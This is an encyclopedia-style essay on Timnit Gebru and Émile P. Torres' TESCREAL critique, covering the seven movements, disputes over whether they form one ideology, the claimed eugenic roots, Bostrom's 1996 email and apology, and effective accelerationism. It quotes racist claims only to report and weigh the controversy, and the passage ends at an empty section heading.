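# The TESCREAL critique: Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres on the ideologies behind AI-risk discourse

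## The term, its authors and how it spread

TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all") is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced the term in 2023 as a critical label. They argue that the seven belong together and descend from eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They also argue that these movements drive both the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do, and the warnings that such a system could end humanity.

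### The authors

Gebru came to the subject from research on the harm that AI systems already do. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. She later co-led Google's ethical AI team, and left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), the paper warned about the models' financial cost, environmental impact and tendency to promote racism. Gebru writes that Google fired her for that work and for raising awareness of workplace discrimination, and most press coverage agrees that it fired her. In *Robots are Racist*, a hostile article from spring 2023, the technology writer Mike Solana contends that she said she would resign unless Google met a list of demands,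 and that Google accepted her resignation. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works independently of the large technology companies.

For roughly the first decade of their career, Torres identified with transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, three of the ideologies in the acronym. Under the name Phil Torres, they wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technology and catastrophe. In 2017 they published an introduction to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. They later turned against all three ideologies, and by 2021 were publishing essays against longtermism. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a June 2023 Truthdig article explaining the term, Torres calls the movement they left "a destructive and dangerous force in the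 world".

### The seven movements

The letters follow, roughly, the order in which the movements appeared.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Globaia's digest of Gebru and Torres' paper dates the popular use of the word to the biologist Julian Huxley in 1957 and the organised movement to the late 1980s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. There is little dispute about what transhumanists want. Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, which attacks the acronym, lists much the same hopes as Torres does, including giving people the echolocation of bats.

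Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, and it was libertarian. Max More co-founded its Extropy Institute in 1988. Extropians used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, with intelligence and order growing without limit. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky both took part in the 1990s, and Yudkowsky later became the best-known advocate of halting AI development. Torres concedes that Extropianism is mostly defunct, but includes it because of what it passed on to the other TESCREAL ideologies.

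The term "singularitarianism" dates from 1991. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to cause a sudden break in history, and they want to steer that break. They reason that a sufficiently capable AI could design a better AI, which could design a still better one, until the result far exceeded any human mind. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the idea.

Cosmism here means the modern version in Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), although an older Russian Cosmism dates from the late nineteenth century. Goertzel, an AI researcher, foresees people merging with machines and uploading their minds. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes his manifesto's prediction that humans "will spread to the stars and roam the universe". Goertzel also popularised the term AGI, and cosmism seems to be in the acronym more for that reason than for the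 size of its following. At a 2023 Truthdig live event with Torres, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said she had not known what cosmism was until the two of them read Goertzel's early book on AGI.

Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009, not the philosophical tradition of Descartes and Leibniz. Its members try to improve their reasoning by studying probability and the common errors of human judgement. Many of them decided early that AI was the most important thing to reason about.

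Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. It developed around the Centre for Effective Altruism, which the philosopher William MacAskill co-founded in 2011. The movement first focused on global poverty.

Longtermism grew out of EA at Oxford and got its name in 2017. It holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism, which MacAskill and Hilary Greaves defended in 2019, makes it the first priority. The case relies on very large numbers, such as Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10^58 people living as digital minds. Anyone who accepts that figure, and who values an act by its effect multiplied by its probability, must count a 1-in-10^40 change in the probability of that future as worth 10^18 lives, over a hundred million times the Earth's present population.

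### AI ethics and AI safety

The acronym appeared amid a dispute between two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics grew out of studies of systems already in use, such as face analysis, search engines and a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. AI safety grew up mostly outside universities, around the fear that highly capable systems would escape control or help someone cause a catastrophe. The two fields share some concerns, including the difficulty of seeing how models reach their outputs, but they publish mostly separately.

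In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro compared AI safety and AI ethics research by using a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, overtaking ethics papers. About 78% of the ethics papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 11% of the safety papers. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

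The gap between 78% and 11% is partly due to how Silva sorted the papers. Silva defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse and loss of control, and allowed each paper only one category. A paper about discrimination would therefore tend to count as ethics whatever its authors called it. The growth of safety research is harder to explain by the definitions. The difference in emphasis also extends beyond conferences. Silva notes that most of the safety frameworks AI companies publish set triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for racial discrimination, with NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions.

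Each side thought the other had its priorities wrong. Asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the prospect of machines replacing people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Both men rank discrimination below extinction without denying that it happens. Silva objects to this ranking, arguing that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it.

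Gebru also objected to the money and position that believers in these ideas had gained. At the Truthdig event, she recalled hearing more than ten years earlier about a speech in which Peter Thiel told an effective altruism conference that AI was the most important thing to work on to save the world. An acquaintance told her the reasoning was that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighs everything else, because so many people might live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous, but harmless as long as its believers stayed on the fringe. By 2023, in her view, they were at the forefront of the field's funding and its largest companies, and were "preventing me from doing my job".

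### From draft to journal

Gebru began the project by approaching Torres about a paper on how eugenic thinking influences the AGI movement. The two soon found the argument hard to write because so many of the people in it had to be described by a long list of affiliations. Torres' standard example is Bostrom, a transhumanist and former Extropian who expects the singularity, knows Goertzel well, has close ties to the Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. Torres proposed the acronym to avoid repeating such lists. DAIR's *TESCREAL* page credits both Gebru and Torres with coining it.

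Gebru presented the argument publicly long before the paper was published, in a keynote titled "Eugenics and the promise of utopia through AGI" at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, held in Raleigh on 8–10 February 2023. Researchers from the company Arthur attended, and their *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023) reports that she answered "a resounding no" to the question of whether to build such technologies. Solana's attack on the talk already quotes the phrase "TESCREAL Bundle" and spells out the seven names. It also argues, as later critics would, that Gebru's worry about an unpredictable, all-purpose machine resembles what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been writing for years.

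On 13 March 2023, Torres set out the idea in a social media thread and said the paper was under review. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems brought news coverage to the beliefs of AI's critics and builders. Torres' Truthdig article followed in June. *First Monday*, an online journal about the internet, published "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence" in April 2024, fourteen months after the talk. For most of the term's first year, supporters and opponents were debating a lecture and a few articles.

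The word "TESCREAList" was loosely defined from the start. The Truthdig article first applies it to someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later to anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". The second definition covers far more people, since someone can be linked to an ideology without believing in it.

### Uptake

Newspapers and magazines began using the term within weeks. Dave Troy used it in *The Washington Spectator* on 1 May 2023 to explain what he called Silicon Valley's rightward turn, and Anjana Ahuja discussed it in the *Financial Times* nine days later. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for a time had "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. In December 2023 the novelist Charles Stross wrote about the idea in *Scientific American*, arguing that technology billionaires were trying to turn the science fiction they had grown up on into reality.

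Gebru and Torres used the term to write about the origins of a research goal in AI, whereas Troy and Stross used it to write about the politics and tastes of rich men. One scholar has since applied it to financial and technology elites who promote psychedelic drugs as medicine. A label that is this easy to extend is useful to campaigners, but each extension makes it harder to say what evidence would count against it.

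Academic authors were citing the argument before it was in print. *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (2023) lists the video of Gebru's talk in its references. Anuja Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (January 2025) summarised the published paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. By November 2026 Silva was treating the bundle as settled background, citing Gebru and Torres for the claim that much of the AI safety movement descends from first-wave eugenics. Silva's data cannot test that claim, because counting papers by topic does not show where their authors' ideas came from.

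Other scholars have objected to the term. When Religion News Service covered it in May 2026, the philosopher Seth Lazar called it "highly polemical" and said it ignored other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

Gebru's standing has grown. Rachael Mellor (2026) lists her among the four winners of the Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel, announced on 30 September 2026. In a Democracy Now! interview the next day, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she called AI companies' talk of superintelligence marketing and said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that the industry is shaping the rules meant to restrain it. Her memoir, *Deep Unlearning* (2027), comes out in the United States in February.

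### The three claims

The critique makes three claims, and each could be true without the others.

In the Truthdig article, Torres argues that the seven movements form a single bundle, "a single entity extended across time" from the late 1980s to the present. In Torres's account, each movement grew out of earlier ones and shares many of the same people. Torres compares them to suburbs that have spread until nobody can find the borders.

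In the abstract of their *First Monday* paper, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They distinguish a first wave of eugenics, which tried to change populations over generations by controlling who had children, from a second wave, which seeks to alter people directly through genetic engineering and other technology. Transhumanism, on their account, began among first-wave eugenicists and later adopted second-wave methods. They add that the racism, ableism and class prejudice of the first wave remain widespread among those building AGI.

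Torres calls the ideologies "a central reason" why OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build AGI, and holds that they also explain the warnings of extinction. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profit, but calls the profit motive "only part of the picture". The claim about influence comes in stronger and weaker forms. Torres wrote in 2023 that little of what was happening in AI made sense outside the TESCREAL framework, while Globaia's digest adds that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideas. The weaker form is enough to support the paper's recommendation that researchers stop trying to build a system that does everything and instead build for "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols".

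## Do the seven movements form one bundle?

The case for treating the seven movements as one starts with a mailing list that the Extropians ran in the 1990s, which was open to people all over the world. In *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, an interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, Torres says the list brought together Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the futurist Anders Sandberg. Yudkowsky went on to shape Rationalism, Goertzel cosmism, and Bostrom longtermism.

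The movements also share funders. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The 2023 Truthdig article adds that Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, largely funded the Future of Life Institute. Globaia also lists him as the top donor to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

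Torres' third argument is that the seven movements share the same hopes and fears. In Torres' account, their members look forward to a future of abundance, very long lives and settlement of the stars, and see AGI as the quickest way there. They fear extinction because an AGI that killed everyone would also destroy that future. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and the next three letters "just variations of transhumanism". Longtermism, Torres said at the Truthdig event, binds the themes of the others into one view of what the future can and ought to be. These connections explain the image of the movements as suburbs with no clear borders.

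Globaia's digest of Gebru and Torres' paper names eighteen leading figures and funders, five of whom appear under more than one ideology. Bostrom appears under four and Yudkowsky under three. Max More, MacAskill and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded EA, appear under two each. Without Bostrom, the names separate into a transhumanist and Rationalist group, an EA and longtermist group, and Goertzel alone under cosmism. The main remaining link between the first two groups is then MIRI, which the digest lists under singularitarianism, Rationalism and longtermism. The movements do share founders, but only a few, and a list of famous names is weak evidence about the thousands of people who joined later.

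### A common background or a common creed

Brennan accepts much of this. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths, but Brennan points out that they can only have this argument because they agree on so much else. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats as seen by a medieval peasant, who would notice that both parties believe in elections and free criticism of rulers, and would need a term like "liberal democracy" to make sense of their quarrels. In the same way, "TESCREAL" can help an outsider follow a conversation in Silicon Valley.

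Brennan objects that Torres infers the beliefs of everyone in a conversation from the conversation's premises. Two political parties can both accept elections and still have different manifestos. Similarly, an effective altruist may find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

Torres' writing supports more than one reading. In the Truthdig article, Torres acknowledges that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views, and includes people who disagree sharply about AI in the bundle. But Torres also calls the bundle "essentially, a 'religion' for atheists" and attributes to all its factions a "fundamentalist belief" in technology. Brennan is responding to statements of this second kind, which are common in Torres' writing.

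Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, and James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, went further in a June 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They called the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with contradictory tenets. For example, the Extropians put Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* on their official reading list and trusted free markets to develop technology safely, whereas many longtermists want governments to control who may build AGI. Hughes is himself something of a counterexample, since he has argued for left-wing transhumanism for decades. He and Sennesh discussed their objections to the acronym again in November 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, which also covered the limits of "bourgeois futurism".

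The movements' incompatibility is strong evidence against a common creed but much weaker evidence against a common history, since movements with the same origin often end up contradicting each other. "Conspiracy theory" also seems the wrong name for Torres's account, which mostly describes people who corresponded on mailing lists, published books and gave money under their own names.

Oliver Habryka, who revived LessWrong in 2017 and runs it today, jokes about the acronym in a podcast interview, *The Deep Lore of LightHaven, with Oliver Habryka*. After ten years of working in the area, he says, "I've never in my life met a cosmist." He agrees there is "a meaningful thing here", a large extended ecosystem that needs a name, and he can see why people want a shorter one. But he refuses to use this one because he thinks its inventors meant it to smear the people it describes, and he compares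 adopting it to accepting the label "baby killers".

His own name for the ecosystem combines rationalist, effective altruist, AI safety, existential risk and, in one version, longtermist. The name covers the last three movements in the acronym but none of the first four. So a leading insider and the critics agree that Rationalism, EA and longtermism belong together, but they disagree about whether the older transhumanist movements still belong with them.

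### Who counts as a TESCREAList

The two definitions in the Truthdig article lead to different answers. The strict one ("most or all" of the bundle) requires at least four of the seven movements, while the loose one requires links to only two. The table applies both definitions to four people, including Andreessen as a supporter of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation.

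| Person | Strict: endorses most or all | Loose: linked to more than one |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes, if his Extropian years still count | Yes |
| William MacAskill | Doubtful | Yes |
| Marc Andreessen | Only if e/acc counts as endorsing the older movements | Yes, through similar ideas |
| An effective altruist who funds only malaria nets | No | No, unless other people's links count |

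Yudkowsky reaches four with transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and Rationalism. MacAskill holds two of the views, EA and longtermism, and reaches three if we accept Torres's description of him as an advocate of transhumanism. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* also makes a moral case for settling space. Counting that as cosmism would bring him to four, though he has never called himself a cosmist. Whether he fits the strict definition therefore depends on whether a person must accept a movement or only agree with some of its conclusions. Torres names him as an example of a TESCREAList straight after giving the loose definition, which avoids this problem.

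Andreessen does not belong to any of the seven movements in the way that Yudkowsky belongs to Rationalism. He put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, but it is hard to know how seriously he meant it.

The malaria donor belongs to only one of the seven movements, and so falls outside both definitions unless "linked" includes belonging to a movement whose leaders and funders are longtermists. Torres has rejected that reading, writing in a later FAQ that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare are not TESCREALists. That is sensible, and it means the "EA" in the acronym stands for only part of effective altruism.

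Another problem with counting letters is that they are not independent. If Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are all variations of transhumanism, as Torres says, then every Extropian automatically has two letters. A transhumanist who adopts all three variations could have four and pass the strict test without ever having heard of effective altruism. Similarly, an effective altruist who comes to care most about the far future passes the loose test by changing their mind about one question.

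### What surveys and grants show

R. U. Sirius, a writer with long ties to transhumanism, asked Torres in an interview for the magazine Mindplex whether a lot of people "buy into the whole philosophical bundle." Surveys of effective altruists provide part of the answer.

Surveys of effective altruists show a close connection between EA and its two neighbours in the acronym, rationalism and longtermism. According to Longterm Wiki, 31% of respondents to a 2014 survey had first heard of EA through LessWrong. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* reports that 42% of respondents to the 2019 survey had changed the cause they focused on since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks, so about 23% of all respondents had joined for another cause and then turned to the long term. More involved members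 also tended to favour longtermist causes more, although Rethink Priorities warns against reading too much into that relationship. This fits Torres' account of one movement growing into the next.

The surveys also show that many effective altruists kept their existing priorities. In a round of the *EA Survey* with roughly 3,000 respondents, global poverty, AI risk and biosecurity were the three highest-rated causes. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports similarly mixed results for 2024. At least half of respondents thought that every cause on the list deserved significant resources. Over a third rated climate change near the top, while about as many wanted it to receive few or no resources. These answers show that respondents did not share a single ranking of the world's problems.

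Funding is harder to interpret. Brennan says that large EA funders such as Open Philanthropy keep a "portfolio", funding both work that helps people now and work aimed at the future. Longterm Wiki summarises a compilation of grants made through 2025 by Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The compilation first reported a shift from global health towards AI and longtermist work, but its author later revised the conclusions, so it is weak evidence for either side.

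All of these figures concern the later letters of the acronym. A respondent who ranks AI risk first may be a transhumanist or may just be afraid of dying, and a question about causes doesn't show which.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism is the hardest movement to fit into the bundle, because its supporters define themselves against effective altruists. The movement appeared online in 2022, and its best-known theorist is Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos". It drew wide attention in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within a week, and the press described the affair as a fight between accelerationists and effective altruists.

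In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres fairly describes how accelerationists and longtermists disagree. Verdon puts the chance of an AGI catastrophe at "zero or near zero", and most accelerationists oppose regulation. They want advanced AI released openly, so that many good systems can counter a bad one. Longtermists think the danger may be grave and want the state involved. The two groups also have different goals for the future. Longtermists want as much moral value as possible, which they might understand as the total of pleasurable experience. Verdon wants civilisation to capture ever more energy, first a planet's, then a star's, then a galaxy's, because he believes the laws of thermodynamics favour it. Torres notes that even if the physics were right, it would not establish what people ought to do.

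Torres nevertheless calls all this a "family dispute" and the two visions of the future "more or less identical". Both camps want a huge population spread across galaxies and want consciousness to survive, and neither insists that conscious beings be biological. Members of both have said much the same. Verdon, who named his company Extropic, remarked that "EA and e/acc align on quite a few things". When someone on Twitter asked for a word for people who are "e/acc" about everything except a few things such as nuclear weapons, bioweapons and AI-enabled warfare, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied "doomer". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" apart from building human-level AI.

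Andreessen takes the same long view in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. *A techno-pessimist manifesto*, a hostile commentary, quotes him as saying that the Earth could easily hold 50 billion people, with far more to come as humanity settles other planets. He also calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Yet he lists "existential risk" among the enemies of progress. Torres answers that Andreessen has his own existential risk in mind, the people who want to slow AI down. This stretches the term a long way. If both believing in existential risk and attacking the idea place someone in the bundle, a person's attitude to existential risk is no evidence of whether they belong.

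Torres also imagines a map of ideologies five feet across, with accelerationism and EA about an inch apart and AI ethics three feet away. That is a fair map of hopes for the distant future, but on a map of attitudes to regulating AI now, many longtermists would be closer to AI ethics researchers than to Andreessen. Torres would also have unexpected neighbours on that second map, since Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

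### The replacement of humanity

In 2025 Torres proposed a new belief that might unite the bundle. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors, such as intelligent machines or genetically modified descendants. Torres argues that when TESCREALists warn of human extinction they mean only the final kind, and that nearly all of them either want our species replaced or would not mind if it were. Torres calls the first position pro-extinctionism and the second "extinction neutralism". That November, Torres repeated the charge against technology leaders in *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* (2025).

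If this were right, it would supply the shared doctrine that Brennan finds missing. Some of the people Torres quotes do hold that doctrine. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued that "we should engineer our extinction" so that artificial creatures with better lives can use the Earth's resources. Google co-founder Larry Page considers digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in San Francisco on building a "worthy successor" to humanity.

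None of these three is among the eighteen people in Globaia's digest, and the evidence about those eighteen is weaker. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice humanity for superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, if that were "the only way, and a reliable way" to get them. The conditions matter because Yudkowsky has spent years arguing that nobody knows how to build such beings. When a *New York Times* columnist asked Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated at length before saying yes. He later added that he would rather keep his body than have a computer program simulate him.

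Ord writes that reaching our full potential would probably mean "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Torres concedes that Ord never says the species should then die out, but argues that it would, because posthumans would find ordinary humans a waste of resources and have good reason to kill them. Ord can reject this prediction about posthumans without giving up anything he has said. Torres' definition also does not distinguish between a species that machines wipe out and one whose members choose, over many generations, to change until biologists would classify their descendants as a new species. Ord's sentence fits gradual, chosen change at least as well as it fits extermination.

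## The claim of eugenic roots and the texts cited for it

Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL ideologies descend from the old eugenics movement, that they share prejudices with it, and that enhancing humans through technology is itself eugenics. These claims need different evidence, but Torres often moves from one to another within a few paragraphs.

### From Galton to longtermism

Francis Galton, Charles Darwin's cousin, popularised the idea of eugenics in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) and coined the word in 1883. As Torres explains in Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, positive eugenics encouraged people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children, for instance through "better baby" contests in the United States. Negative eugenics tried to stop people judged unfit from having children. California sterilised some 20,000 people against their will under a programme that ran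 from 1909 to 1979. The Nazis studied this programme and went on to sterilise more than 400,000 people and murder another 300,000. In Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*, Torres stresses that the practice continued after the Nazis, until 1975 in Sweden, and that Japan repealed its eugenic law only in 1996.

The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director of UNESCO, connects this first wave to transhumanism. Riskin (2026), in *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, writes that he "personifies the conjunction of genetics, eugenics, and the modern synthesis". The modern synthesis was the mid-century union of genetics with Darwin's theory. According to Oliver Dürr in the magazine Seen & Unseen, Huxley was using the word "transhumanism" by 1951, six years before the essay that popularised it. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In 1962 he told a symposium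 that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning that its hereditary quality was declining, and called for new techniques of human reproduction. Torres acknowledges that the rise of Nazism had convinced Huxley that eugenicists should reject racism. This part of the genealogy is well supported, because Huxley promoted both eugenics and transhumanism and saw them as a single project.

The link from Huxley to Max More's circle is less certain. The Extropy Institute was founded three decades after Huxley's essay, and a shared word and hope do not prove that More's circle got its ideas from him. Later transhumanists did claim Huxley, though, and Bostrom's 2005 history of the movement quotes him as a forerunner. From the Extropians onwards, the ideas passed mostly through Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

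Torres' primer traces effective altruism to Peter Singer's 1972 article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", which compares a child starving abroad to a child drowning in a nearby pond. Torres says longtermism formed when some effective altruists came across Bostrom's papers at the end of the 2000s. On this account, longtermism descends from both transhumanism and Singer, but effective altruism's charity work, such as handing out malaria nets, does not descend from Huxley.

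### Attitudes to intelligence

Eugenicists used IQ tests to identify people they called "feeble-minded". According to Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL movements' "obsession with IQ" to these eugenicists. Their most concrete example is PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value"), a score the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for rating people. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist quoted in Globaia's digest, reported that a candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points and that only those above 120 could gain any. People working on poverty or climate change got low values, and people working on AI got the highest.

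The "instrumental" value in PELTIV means usefulness to a cause, not moral worth, and PELTIV did not concern who should have children. Selective employers also rank people by ability without being eugenicists. But few would deduct points for an average IQ, and the trial is good evidence of the elitism Cremer describes, in which members revere a few leaders for their intellect.

Evidence about heredity and race bears more directly on the eugenics charge. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (January 2023), Torres quotes a leaked email in which Scott Alexander, an influential Rationalist blogger, called "human biodiversity" "probably partially correct". The term refers to the view that groups differ in traits such as intelligence for genetic reasons. Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu took data linking IQ to poverty and crime from *The Bell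 Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's 1994 book. One member of the Extropian mailing list wanted "the separation of the white and black races", though others objected. In 1997 the Extropians at MIT sent new students a pamphlet claiming that the university's women and minority students were, on average, less intelligent than the rest.

Some of Torres' other examples are weaker. Torres cites a 2019 tweet in which Yudkowsky worried about falling IQ scores in Norway, but Yudkowsky also pointed out in the tweet that the fall appears within families, which rules out immigration and "dysgenic reproduction" as causes. Torres also cites a ten-part eugenics programme, with cash bonuses for parents of promising children, that Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 after someone asked him to design one and "be creative". Torres concedes that it was a fictional exercise but uses it as evidence of how comfortable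 the community is with the subject.

Torres also includes Singer, who wrote with a co-author in 1985 that "some infants with severe disabilities should be killed". Many disabled people find this abhorrent. But Singer argues mainly from the infant's prospects, the family's interests and the moral status of newborns, and does not propose such killing as a way to improve the population's genes.

Torres says that not every effective altruist or longtermist holds such views, but that influential members express, promote "or at least tolerate" them. The quotations support this, but not the stronger statement in Gebru and Torres' paper that discriminatory attitudes are "pervasive", because the worst things prominent people have written cannot show how common those beliefs are among everyone else.

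### Enhancement and coercion

Philosophers use the term "liberal eugenics" for the view that parents should be free to choose their children's genetic traits, in contrast to the "authoritarian" eugenics of sterilisation laws. Gebru and Torres class transhumanism as liberal eugenics, and so do some of its defenders. In a 2014 paper on selecting embryos for intelligence, Bostrom estimated that ten rounds of selection, with new embryos made each time from the stem cells of those just selected, could raise IQ by up to 130 points.

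Defenders answer that sterilising a woman against her will is morally very different from letting her choose between embryos. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, which Bostrom mostly wrote, condemns both the coercion of the old programmes and their "racialist and classist assumptions". Bostrom writes in *Apology for an Old Email* that he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". He favours wide parental choice, and points out that clinics in the United States and Britain already offer genetic screening during IVF.

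Torres doubts that the difference would last in practice. If most parents want the same traits, a society could become more uniform without any law requiring it, and if only the rich could afford enhancement, inequality would grow. Another reason for doubt is that every new version of eugenics has come with a promise that this time the science is good and there is no prejudice. Not all advocates of enhancement insist on choice, either. Savulescu once argued that "moral bioenhancement", the use of biology to make people behave better, should be compulsory.

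The baby contests also support Torres's argument. Much of positive eugenics relied on encouragement, so a programme can belong to the eugenic tradition without using force. "Eugenics" is therefore a defensible name for selecting embryos for intelligence. But most of the horror people attach to the word comes from the sterilisations and murders, and a critic who uses the broad definition still has to show that voluntary selection would do comparable harm.

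### Bostrom's email

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student in London, joined a discussion on the Extropian list about offensive ways of communicating. He gave as an example the sentence that black people "are more stupid than whites", and said that he liked it and thought it true. He said that he meant a difference in average IQ, that he might be wrong about the facts, and that he did not dislike black people or think it fair to treat them badly. He added that most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, and used a racial slur to illustrate this. He concluded that he and others on the list might enjoy such bluntness but that it would not persuade outsiders.

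Torres found the email in 2022 and contacted Sandberg to check that it was real. Bostrom heard about this and published the email himself, with an apology dated 9 January 2023. He called the email "disgusting" and said that he "completely" repudiated it, that it did not represent his views "then or now", and that he had first apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He blamed unequal education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive ability. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise, and he left the question to others.

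Critics focused on that last answer. Bostrom had called the slur repulsive but had not said that the claim about intelligence was false. Torres argues that a good apology shows remorse and an understanding of the harm, and takes steps to put things right, whereas Bostrom's seemed more concerned with public relations. The apology opens with his fear of "smear campaigns". Bostrom did list several charities he had donated to over the years, including the Black Health Alliance.

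Torres infers that Bostrom probably still believes what he wrote in 1996. Bostrom declined to take a position in his apology, which was a serious omission because he was apologizing for having taken one, but it does not establish that he still holds that view. According to Wikipedia's article *Nick Bostrom*, the chair of Oxford's philosophy faculty board told students that she was "appalled and upset" by the email. The university investigated, and on 10 August 2023 it told Bostrom that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it considered his apology sincere. Bostrom added this passage to the apology.

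### "Dysgenic" pressures

Torres treats the email mainly as background to Bostrom's later publications, beginning with his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. The paper lists "dysgenic" pressures (the quotation marks are Bostrom's) among the ways civilisation might survive but never reach a posthuman stage. Bostrom writes that intellectual achievement and fertility seem to be negatively correlated "in some places", and that over a long period humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Torres quotes these lines and sees a racial implication in them, because white people tended to have fewer children than other groups at the time.

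Torres does not quote the next three paragraphs, in which Bostrom gives reasons not to worry. Bostrom writes that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect, though nobody had settled whether it reflected real gains in ability. He also expects that genetic engineering will soon let parents choose genes associated with intelligence and health, and that natural evolution is so slow that other developments will make the question moot. He then judges this class of risks much less probable than sudden disasters and advises readers not to let it dominate their thinking.

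Bostrom raised the danger and dismissed it within a page, so quoting only the first half misrepresents him. The full passage does not entirely clear him, because one of his reassurances is that parents will be able to select for intelligence, which is what Gebru and Torres mean by second-wave eugenics. In a 2017 chapter, he and Sandberg wrote that IQ "correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies", citing three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which compares the test scores and family sizes of white and non-white Americans. That later citation is better evidence for Torres' case than the 2002 passage.

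### Saving lives in rich countries

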